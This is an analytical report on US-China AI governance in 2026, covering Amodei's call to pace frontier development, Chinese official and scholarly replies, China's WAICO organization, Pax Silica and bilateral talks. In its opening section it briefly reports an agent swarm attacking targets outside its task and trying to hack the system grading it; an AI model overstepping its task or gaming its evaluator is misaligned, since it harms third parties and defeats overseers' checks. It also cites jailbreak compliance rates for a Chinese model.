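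### What Amodei proposed

The occasion was *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September in which Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. Two things had convinced him. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in the OpenAI incident at Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

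He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well, but he was not asking anyone to stop training models. He had seen little point in the pause others proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful ones go wrong.

His plan had three steps, which he did not insist on taking strictly in order:

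- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that employees have, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and asked governments to require it of the others.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves.
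- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over "authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party". If they slowed by more, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. A longer lead would permit a longer slowdown, so Amodei wanted to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" to provide "breathing room", as quoted in Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. He wanted to do this through the chip and equipment restrictions, a crackdown on unauthorized distillation by companies in authoritarian countries, and stronger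 security at American AI companies against model theft.

Amodei also explained why he wanted the United States to keep its lead, in a passage that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes in full. He thought that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He expected Chinese projects to run the alignment risks that, in his view, American companies were carefully preventing. Even if those projects avoided such risks, he thought China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-directed drones.

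In May, Anthropic had made the case at more length in *2028* (2026), a policy paper that sets out two scenarios for 2028. The paper argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI might remove this limit. It also argues that a close race would itself be bad for safety, because companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. On this account, a large American lead is a safety measure. Someone could believe this sincerely, but the argument would also suit anyone who simply wanted America to win.

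Within two days, most of Amodei's main rivals had supported the essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators on the same terms, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, said that the essay pointed to the "right path forward" and connected it to his own proposal for a standards body that would test frontier models before release, according to Sharma (2026) in *From AI race to AI brakes*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the evaluators but wanted both closed and open-source models to thrive and did not want a handful of entities to control the technology. These were mostly short posts about pacing and evaluators, so they are poor evidence of what the executives thought about Amodei's passages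 on China.

### How China replied

The first official Chinese replies came on Monday, 14 September. Asked about the supposed danger of a Chinese advantage, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned in general terms against fearmongering and confrontation, and said everyone should promote the open and inclusive development of AI. In the remarks that newspapers quoted, he took no position on whether development should slow down.

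China's commerce ministry was blunter, taking the essay as more evidence that Washington was seeking "technological hegemony", according to remarks in the Global Times. Stan objected that the ministry had treated a chief executive's personal blog post as White House policy. The objection is strong, because the president rejected the idea the same day. But the chip restrictions that Amodei wanted to tighten were already American policy, and dealing with them is part of the commerce ministry's job.

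China Daily argued that the executives' "coordinated play" was meant to blunt China's advance, win favorable policies at home, and keep investors enthusiastic about American AI. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the passage. The newspaper compared the proposed coordination to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. It also saw the essay as a sign that American restrictions were moving from hardware to software, because curbs on chips and equipment had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models.

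The Global Times editorial that used the phrase "Cold War playbook" accused Amodei of trying to hold back China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to exclude it from global AI governance. The phrase had already appeared in a headline about an earlier Amodei essay on The Decoder, a Western technology site: *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But the editorial also accepted that AI could be dangerous. According to The Straits Times, it argued that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development".

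Four days later, Global Times published a longer investigation, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), which included interviews with Chinese analysts. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, called the slowdown a sophisticated move by the front-runners to turn short-term technical leads into "lasting institutional barriers" and complete a shift "from racers to rule-setters". Liu Dian of Fudan University said established companies could absorb the costs of testing, audits and compliance, while newer and smaller ones would struggle. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences said the fight was over who defines the rules of the global industry.

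While these three mostly made the commercial argument, Liang Huaixin of the University of International Business and Economics made the geopolitical one. He (or perhaps his interviewer) focused less on audits than on the essay's recommendations to Washington on chips and distillation. He concluded that demands "framed as about AI safety" revealed a desire to preserve the American advantage and "consolidate technological hegemony".

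According to Stan, Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecommunications and technology policy, pointed out that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually require China's cooperation, yet also recommends restrictions meant to slow China down and openly seeks to widen the American lead. These positions are in tension whatever the motives behind them. Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, made a similar objection in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times. He thought it unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. Amodei had also cited the Cold War's Strategic Arms Limitation Talks as a precedent, which may not have helped, given China's long distrust of arms control.

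### Who writes the rules, and who pays for them?

Anthropic provides the best evidence that the countries that lead in AI write its rules. In its May paper, the company argued that whichever political systems produce the leading models "will shape the rules and norms" for AI, and that this responsibility should rest with democracies. It also hoped that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Chinese commentators could therefore find the goal of locking in a lead stated openly. After the 2025 Paris summit, Anthropic had already asked for the next summit to make both the risks of AI and the need for democracies to keep the lead central.

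The order of Amodei's steps also supports this reading. If companies and governments in democracies agree on standards before approaching Beijing, it will have to decide whether to accept a text it did not write. People outside China object to this too. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that the power to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems should belong to a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any single coalition, and that those exposed to the dangers should help write the rules.

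However, having the best models has not so far given the United States much control over global rules, partly because its government does not want such rules. China writes the rules for its own market and has been free to refuse others', as it did in Seoul. Being ahead probably gives a country more influence over technical methods, such as how to test for a dangerous capability, than over law. That influence can last, since later agreements tend to borrow existing methods, but it is weaker than the power to dictate terms.

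Liu Dian's point about costs is sound economics as far as it goes. Much of the cost of an audit is fixed, and a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. The difference could be very large here. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. That makes the average Chinese company in the group about a thirtieth the size of the average American one, so an audit with the same price for everyone would take about thirty times the share of its revenue. (Some of these companies could still afford it. ByteDance and Alibaba have large businesses outside AI, whereas a start-up such as Zhipu doesn't.)

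Rules can also favor closed models without mentioning them. Earlier in 2026, Amodei proposed that a government agency should be able to block or withdraw dangerous models, and he gave aircraft inspection as an example. The developer of a closed model can quickly comply with a withdrawal order, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so a strict regulator might never allow one to be released. Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, so such a rule would hurt them more than Anthropic. Yann LeCun, a prominent French-American AI researcher, has accused Anthropic of exaggerating dangers to obtain this sort of regulation, as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reported in January 2026. But the different treatment could also be justified, because it is a real safety problem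 that open models can't be recalled, as China's own standards committee acknowledges.

The argument about compliance costs is weakest on who would have to pay them. Amodei addressed his proposals to frontier companies in democracies, and Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to accept the evaluators. An American law would bind American developers wherever they worked, but Chinese developers only if they did business in the United States. Some Western critics therefore made the opposite accusation, that the plan would help China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump against the slowdown. The Chinese and Western critics can both be right only if they have different stages of the plan in mind. A rule that binds only Americans helps China, and compliance costs become a serious concern for Chinese companies only when other countries require the same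 tests for entry to their markets.

### Would a slowdown freeze the ranking?

Chinese commentators are right that a shared speed limit preserves the leader's advantage and, measured in time, increases it. If China is six months behind and both countries halve their speed, the gap in capability between their best models stays the same, but China needs a year instead of six months to cover it.

Some limits could instead narrow the leader's advantage. If governments agreed that nobody may go beyond a certain level of capability without certain safeguards, the leader would reach that level first and have to wait, giving the others time to catch up. Amodei's proposals contain both kinds of limit. On 30 November, he published a second essay with an outline for American legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, it includes safety thresholds that companies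 must meet before advancing their models further, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced successor. Both measures would restrain Anthropic and OpenAI sooner than anyone in China. Yet Amodei repeated in the essay that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", so he presumably would not let the thresholds delay American companies long enough to lose the lead.

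Amodei assumes that if the United States slowed down alone, Chinese projects would keep going and eventually pass the American ones. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a ChinaTalk analysis published in December 2026, reaches a different conclusion. It estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not follow the Americans closely. By following, Chinese developers can distill American models, adopt methods that Americans have already proved, and buy similar training data more cheaply. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who meets less wind by riding behind the leader.

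If the leader slows down, the follower loses some of that help. Suppose that American companies held each new model back for an extra six months of testing. Chinese developers would then also wait six months longer for something to learn from, and the gap might stay where it was or even widen. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI for research would cost the United States part of its lead, but probably not all of it. These are estimates about a policy that no one has tried, and they could easily be wrong. Still, they support the Chinese premise in an unexpected way, because they suggest that even a slowdown by one side would leave the ranking more or less intact. They also weaken Amodei's claim that democracies need to widen the gap before they can afford to slow down. (Not entirely, because ChinaTalk's reasoning relies partly on China being short of chips.)

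The premise about chips and distillation is the easiest to establish, at least as a description of what Amodei wants, because he put it in writing and made keeping the American lead a condition for slowing down. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, so chips are an obvious place to apply pressure. But export controls came before the calls for a slowdown, and they would still leave Chinese companies short of chips if every proposal for testing and pacing were dropped. The export controls do the most to hold China back, and the safety rules add little, at least until they become conditions for trade.

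State media also weaken the prediction that the United States will lock in its lead. China Daily considered the restrictions a failure and pointed to DeepSeek and Kimi K3, which perform well at much lower cost. The Global Times investigation cites Hugging Face figures in which Chinese models account for 41% of downloads, more than the American share, and its analysts insist that barriers put up in the name of safety cannot stop China's open-source development. If all this is true, the Americans are trying to lock in a lead and failing, which is much less alarming than the situation the same newspapers describe elsewhere.

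Other Americans besides Amodei treat the lead as part of safety policy. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and their colleagues published *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a plan for managing the risks of automated AI research. One of its seven areas for action is extending the lead over China, which would gain time and give the United States more leverage in negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more bluntly that China is willing to talk because the United States is ahead. Anthropic wrote that the prospects for productive engagement are best when the United States has a large advantage. A Chinese official who reads these statements has good reason to think that Americans regard the lead as a bargaining tool and intend to have it when negotiations start.

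Beijing would worry less about the American intention to get ahead before slowing down if someone could say how large a lead is enough. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, asked people in Washington, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks their policies imply "the larger, the better". American models have stayed ahead on general measures of capability for the past year, but Americans keep finding other reasons to feel threatened, such as China's electricity supply, its engineers or its data. Qian argues that most of these matter little for frontier models in the period a slowdown would cover. If she is right, a bigger lead would not make Washington comfortable with a slower pace, and "get ahead first" would become a permanent argument against regulating speed at all. The United States would then preserve its lead, as Chinese commentators suspect it intends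 to, but the safety measures that the lead was supposed to make possible would never arrive.

### Motives

The Global Times's evidence about motive is mostly financial. Citing Reuters, it reported that Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public, at a valuation of around $2 trillion, and that Amodei's essay appeared the day after those plans became known. Zhang suggested that talk of a slowdown would let the company present any weakness in its revenue growth as "responsible leadership". Meanwhile, Anthropic had committed to enormous purchases of computing power, including more than $100 billion over ten years from Amazon. The newspaper also repeated The Wall Street Journal's observation that Anthropic had not slowed its own work.

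The essay's timing is weak evidence of a commercial motive. Anthropic had already called in early June for slowing or suspending development, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI research, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). Amodei also signed the petition. The resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, may also have prompted the essay. He had left a few days earlier and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The June statement does not rule out a commercial motive, though, because companies plan share sales of that size well in advance. The contracts for computing power are weak evidence too, because a company needs chips to serve its customers even if it trains new models more slowly.

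The complaint that nobody had slowed down was stronger, but it was not quite accurate even then. OpenAI had paused training on GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users, and its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to The Indian Express. By the end of November, according to Amodei, Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. These delays are modest for companies that describe the danger in such terms, but they are more than a pure marketing exercise would require.

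Some Americans also suspect that the proposal is regulatory capture. David Sacks, formerly Trump's main AI adviser, called it that and wrote that people should "stop pretending the motive for slowdown is purely altruistic". The Global Times quoted him approvingly. But Sacks suspects only a commercial motive. He had earlier argued that "every month counts" because the United States was just six to nine months ahead of China. He opposes the slowdown partly because he wants the American lead to grow, the same aim the Global Times accuses Amodei of hiding.

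Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies have used the fear of China in their lobbying since about 2017. In 2018, for instance, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors. Companies have used this fear to win military contracts and tighter export controls, and very often to argue for less regulation. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, called it an "open secret" in Washington that almost any proposal will go through once its backers mention China. This gives Chinese readers good reason to distrust any American executive who mentions China. But Amodei's essay is unusual in this history, because he used the rivalry to support export controls while asking for more regulation of his own company.

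Trump's reaction is the largest problem for the claim that safety is a cover for American strategy. On 14 September, he said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. He also said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Since he states this aim publicly, he does not need safety as a pretext for it. His remarks confirm the geopolitical aim that Chinese commentators attribute to Washington, but they also show that Washington, at least under Trump, expected safety rules to hinder that aim.

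A risk can be real even if the person warning about it has a bad motive. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not Anthropic gains from people worrying about it. On the day of the Chinese replies, China's own standards committee published a framework that named the same self-accelerating tendency, and its drafters held no shares in Anthropic. The evidence about motive matters instead for deciding whether to trust Americans to design and apply the remedy. Chinese skepticism on that point seems reasonable, and would be even if Amodei were entirely sincere, because he says openly that he would design the remedy to keep China behind.

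His reasons for that deserve skepticism as well. Bauschard points out that Amodei fears AI will escape human control when he writes about safety, but assumes it will obey the state when he writes about China. Bauschard also cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, which warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to a decisive advantage, it might act against Taiwan or the American AI effort before that advantage became permanent. A very large lead could then cause the conflict it was supposed to prevent. Shultz objects to the premise that American companies are "carefully preventing" misalignment, given that OpenAI had just disclosed six more cases of concerning behavior.

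Amodei does have some support on safety practice, however. Anthropic's May paper cites a finding by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation that one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common method of evading safeguards, against 8% for American reference models. It adds that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of the previous year. Anthropic chose these figures to make its case, but they agree with what the China Media Project found when it tried similar methods. A reader who worries about careless developers could reasonably prefer that the Americans stay ahead. But this evidence doesn't show that withholding chips makes Chinese developers more careful.

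### How Chinese scholars qualify the argument

Few of the Chinese critics reject safety cooperation itself. The Global Times investigation concedes that legitimate concerns about AI require global discussion. On the same day that China Daily mocked the executives' club, it urged China and the United States to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and it welcomed the planned official talks, as The Straits Times reported. These writers oppose arrangements that tie safety to a permanent American lead, which leaves room for other kinds of cooperation.

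State media also make some scholars sound more one-sided than they are. On 14 September, the Global Times enlisted several researchers against Amodei, including Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University. According to Stan's summary, she made the fair but limited point that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Eleven days earlier, she had published her own view of US-China relations, which was much more critical of both governments.

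Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, sees the two governments increasingly agreeing that AI safety matters while trusting each other less. She describes a series of reciprocal moves. After the release of Kimi K3, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. American officials considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. A Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. Xiao fears that this pattern could undermine the official dialogue before it gets going.

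Her criticism of Washington resembles the lock-in argument but claims less. She writes that the United States says it wants to discuss shared risks from frontier models while treating China's frontier AI as a strategic threat and expanding sanctions and export controls. She considers this contradictory but doesn't suggest that the American concern about safety is insincere, so her remedies are practical, such as not announcing new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting.

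Xiao also criticizes Beijing. Chinese officials have consistently asked for substantive technical engagement instead of politicized discussion, but as of September 2026 they had not publicly set out a clear agenda or specific objectives for the renewed talks. As a result, she writes, they left the United States to shape much of the international narrative and many of the proposed topics. On her account, then, the Americans had so much control over the agenda, a common Chinese complaint, because Beijing had not published its own.

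## What does China propose in place of US-led rules?

Beijing has been much more forthcoming about how the world should govern AI than about its talks with Washington. Its position on global governance has changed little since October 2023, when Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In this short, nonbinding list of principles, China asked governments to keep AI under human control, test systems according to their risk, and respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they supply. It also opposed blocs and technology barriers that hold other countries back, and supported talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI.

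In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution drafted by China on capacity-building, the diplomatic term for helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and data they need to use AI. The resolution, which covers only nonmilitary AI, calls for richer members to help poorer ones. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, which probably helped this one pass without a vote and with American support. China added its own capacity-building plan that September and has held training workshops since. One at Peking University in September 2026 drew representatives of 37 countries, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value*.

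The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is longer, with 13 points on subjects including data centers, energy use and common standards. On safety, China asked governments to assess risks, agree on a framework for managing them and share information about threats, but it proposed no deadlines or penalties. Three days after the White House issued an action plan for winning the AI race, China published its plan in Shanghai and, on the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organization for AI.

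China released several more texts around the World AI Conference in July 2026. *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026), from the Shanghai Municipal Government, lists an action plan on AI cooperation and development and another on AI ethics among the main results. The cooperation plan came from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. The internet regulator, the CAC, issued an initiative on governing AI agents. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, highlighted that the planning agency's text pledges scientific "public goods" for the Global South (roughly, developing countries) and that the regulator's includes a section on "respecting diverse governance models". Neither agency has authority over foreign governments, so these are offers and suggestions.

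### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the only treaty in this program. Twenty-nine countries signed it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Seven more signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026), and by 12 August China's foreign minister put the total at 38.

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 participating countries in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Sixteen are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe: Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. The most populous after China are Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Russia. A Chinese science-exchange center estimates that the 37 cover nearly half of the world's population and territory, though China alone has more than a third of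 those people.

The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out that no G7 or EU country has joined. India's absence may hurt more, because China presents the organization as an answer to the needs of the Global South. Anna Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, explains that India wants to represent the Global South itself, partly through the AI summit it hosted. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also stayed out, so only seven of the 11 members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, have signed. When BRICS leaders met in Delhi in September, they welcomed the Shanghai conference but did not mention the organization, which China had founded the day before the conference opened. Bangladesh chose to be an observer, and Singapore was still considering its invitation.

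Sytnik, who sits on a Russian expert council on BRICS, also describes the agreement's terms. Each member has one vote in a council, which tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority. A secretariat carries out the council's decisions. WAICO may deal only with civilian AI, and members settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration. The council must consider regional balance when it elects a chair, but it does not have to rotate the post. WAICO intends to help align technical standards, but it has no permanent, independent body of scientists to advise it. Sytnik doubts that equal votes will give members an equal part in preparing the council's decisions, and I expect a secretariat in Shanghai to have considerable influence over that preparation.

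The agreement provides for annual dues and lets WAICO accept voluntary contributions from governments, companies and individuals if the council approves. Sytnik found no limit on one donor's share and no requirement to publish a record of the money received, so China or a Chinese company could pay for most of the work without having to disclose it. There is no budget to examine yet. At a first meeting in Beijing in November 2026, delegates were still working through draft rules for the council, the secretariat and the finances. An Iranian official hoped the council would hold its first formal session the following month, according to the Iranian state broadcaster IRIB's *پیشنهاد ایران برای ایجاد دپارتمان اخلاق هوش مصنوعی*. Many signatories had not finished ratifying the agreement when Sytnik wrote. Klerk's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says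 the agreement took effect on 26 November, though perhaps only for Russia.

SESEC describes three priorities for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO): training people and widening access to AI, matching countries that want AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, adds technical standards and support for open-source software. Chinese companies could profit from the matching service because they are the obvious suppliers. The day after the signing, China's planning agency and foreign ministry met the signatories to discuss industrial cooperation as well as governance, according to Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织(WAICO)推进会成功召开* (2026).

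None of these functions involves inspecting a model or stopping its release. WAICO is therefore a poor substitute for the institute network, whose members develop methods for testing models, or for the oversight institution that twenty countries asked for in September.

### Pax Silica and the Kazakh problem

Pax Silica is the American grouping most often compared with WAICO. Washington launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors and critical minerals, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. Outlook Business' *China Or US?* puts its membership at around two dozen, including Japan, Australia and South Korea. Members cooperate on supply chains and on investment and export controls. In June 2026, 35 governments, including some outside Pax Silica, signed an American statement on AI opportunity.

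| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Treaty, with a council and secretariat | Nonbinding declaration |
| Size | 38 signatories by August 2026 | About two dozen members |
| Main work | Training, access to AI, standards | Supply chains, investment, export controls |
| Membership of both | The agreement does not forbid it | A draft US letter warns against it |

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. It was the only country known to have joined both when Reuters obtained the US State Department's draft letter to the 35 governments. In the draft, the department warned that countries that joined "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations could lose their place in Pax Silica. A US official explained it as "you can't have it both ways." Reuters could not establish when the letter would be sent.

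China says any state may join WAICO. In a People's Daily article in November, its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. The invitation carried little risk for Beijing, since Trump had just rejected global governance of AI at the UN. But it makes China's complaint about closed clubs more persuasive, especially to a government that has seen the American draft.

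### Why the program appeals to countries without frontier companies

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), contains some of the best evidence that China is offering what many governments want. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in early July and received more than 1,500 submissions. Most nongovernment groups ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to capacity-building. A country with no frontier AI company has no frontier models to test or slow down, but it may well lack engineers and computing power.

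Such a country could also suffer from other people's safety rules, which is why Pakistan warned the Security Council against using safety to deny technology. If the leading countries decided which buyers were safe enough for advanced chips or models, Pakistan would have no vote on the decision and might be refused. Iran, which is under American sanctions, made a similar demand at the WAICO meeting in November, asking for fair and affordable access to computing power and models, as Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reported. (Its delegate also condemned American and Israeli military uses of AI, which are outside WAICO's remit.)

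Pakistan's principle has a limit, though, because safety sometimes requires denying technology. Hardly anyone thinks that a model able to help make a biological weapon should be available to every buyer. It is harder to settle who decides when a refusal is justified, and neither the Pakistani statement nor the WAICO agreement provides a way to do so.

China prefers to have AI rules made at the UN, where every country has a seat. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", and that he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative. Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, used almost the same language in September, warning against letting individual countries and a handful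 of enterprises monopolize AI.

Yet China built its organization, WAICO, outside the UN. Sytnik's explanation is that the UN can help 193 states agree on principles but does not hand out chips, cloud computing or rights to models. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI that would support skills, data and affordable computing, much the same things as WAICO. Some observers therefore see WAICO as a natural partner for the UN, while others see it as an attempt to set standards and create dependence before the UN agrees on anything binding. Graylin thinks the critics are right about China's intent but that the work itself does complement the UN's, and he recommends that Western countries take part as observers.

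Sovereignty is the principle with the widest appeal, because governments can want it for very different reasons. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, in a position paper for a UN meeting in July, wrote that countries should respect each other's "digital sovereignty" and choose their own technological paths. Brazil or Kenya may see this as a way to avoid depending on American companies, while Myanmar's government may be more interested in avoiding questions about how it uses AI on its own citizens. According to Tehran Times, the WAICO agreement sets no conditions on members' political systems or values.

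China's practical help is modest so far. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and promised AI cooperation centers with the African Union and with ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc. China will also give 30 countries a weather-warning system called MAZU.

### Open-weight models as diplomacy

A developing country can benefit from China's open-weight models without waiting for WAICO. A ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own machines does not have to send its data abroad, and no foreign company can raise the price or cut off access. Pan Jingyu directs a Chinese center for AI cooperation with members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security bloc. In Global Times' *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area* (2026), Pan argued that cheap, open Chinese models have weakened the dominance of a few technology giants and could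 let poorer countries skip stages of development.

Chinese models account for 41% of Hugging Face downloads, but this is a crude measure of their popularity because one engineer can download a model many times and never use it. Commercial evidence also suggests that they are popular. Graylin heard in Shanghai that Chinese users pay little for text models, so foreign demand has become the main source of growth for Chinese developers. It seemed to him that these developers release their models openly more for commercial reasons than political ones.

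Kristy Loke, one of Graylin's co-authors, sees a longer strategy. In her view, American sanctions from 2018 onward persuaded Beijing to develop core technologies at home while keeping its links with foreign innovators, and the success of DeepSeek's open models reinforced that approach. She thinks Beijing's commitment extends to sharing know-how and infrastructure, and would last even if companies changed how they release their models. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China is more critical, writing in DigiChina that the popularity of the models gives China a rare chance to make the world dependent on its technology, particularly while cheap, open American alternatives are lacking.

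The safety objection is still that nobody can recall released weights. This is hard to fix because Pakistan is attracted to models that no foreign company can switch off, and the developer of such a model cannot switch it off in an emergency either.

Beijing may be reconsidering open access to China's most capable AI models. In July 2026, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models, after meetings with large technology companies about restricting foreign access to the best ones, including some not yet released. Yet the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to close their models. He suggests that they may not have been told, that officials may disagree, or that the planned restriction may be narrower than a general move away from open weights. Loke expects testing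 before release and rules that vary with risk, but no blanket ban.

The reason for any restriction would matter. Rebecca Arcesati, also writing in DigiChina, could not tell whether officials were worried about misaligned models or about know-how leaking abroad. Withholding only models that had failed a test for dangerous capabilities would match what many Western safety researchers recommend. But if officials withheld the best models to protect a Chinese advantage, Pakistan's warning about the denial of technology would apply to Beijing too.

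### Dependence, influence and diversity

Critics worry about dependence even if the models stay open. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of infrastructure projects abroad, and asks whether members will end up adopting Chinese-led standards. The model weights are probably the smallest part of this problem, because a country can replace a downloaded model more easily than data centers or officials trained on one company's products. Sytnik adds that China already writes its national technical requirements into contracts and aid programs abroad. Once a government's tenders follow a standard that Chinese suppliers already meet, other suppliers have to adapt. WAICO could help spread such standards without the power to impose them. The Business Times similarly argues that it can shape how people use AI without formal authority.

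All this assumes that WAICO succeeds, and Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies have not been particularly successful. She considers this offer more attractive than most, because developing countries can't afford the best American models and are tired of following rules made elsewhere. But she wanted to see a broader range of countries sign before she would believe in it. The eight later signatories on SESEC's list, Iran, Vietnam, Brunei, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Dominica and Georgia, add little to that range.

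China's promise to protect cultural diversity is the easiest to doubt. In Shanghai, Xi said that AI should not erode the cultural uniqueness of other nations. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build a language model from its own government data, its indigenous languages and traditional Chinese characters, partly to depend less on Chinese models. Chinese models' answers to the China Media Project's questions about Uyghur culture suggest that the models China exports can also undermine cultural diversity.

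Costigan and Sytnik both question how long China can keep speaking for the developing world when it has the second-largest economy and some of the best AI. Sytnik, writing from a WAICO member country, advises Moscow to treat the organization as one channel among several. She also says Beijing might use it as a bargaining chip with Washington, which should worry the smaller members more than Russia.

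## What have the official talks produced since 2024?

Chinese and American officials have held two meetings on AI that both governments acknowledge, one in Geneva in May 2024 and one in New York in September 2026. Their presidents also raised the subject at three summits in 2026. On paper, the two governments have agreed to keep talking and to set up a line for warning each other about AI incidents. Xi and Biden also reached an understanding about nuclear weapons in late 2024. Much of the newspaper reporting on the talks relies on only one of the governments, and a good deal of it on Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

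### Why Geneva failed

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. The results were modest, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). By 2026 some Americans were calling the meeting a failure.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment blames mismatched delegations. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

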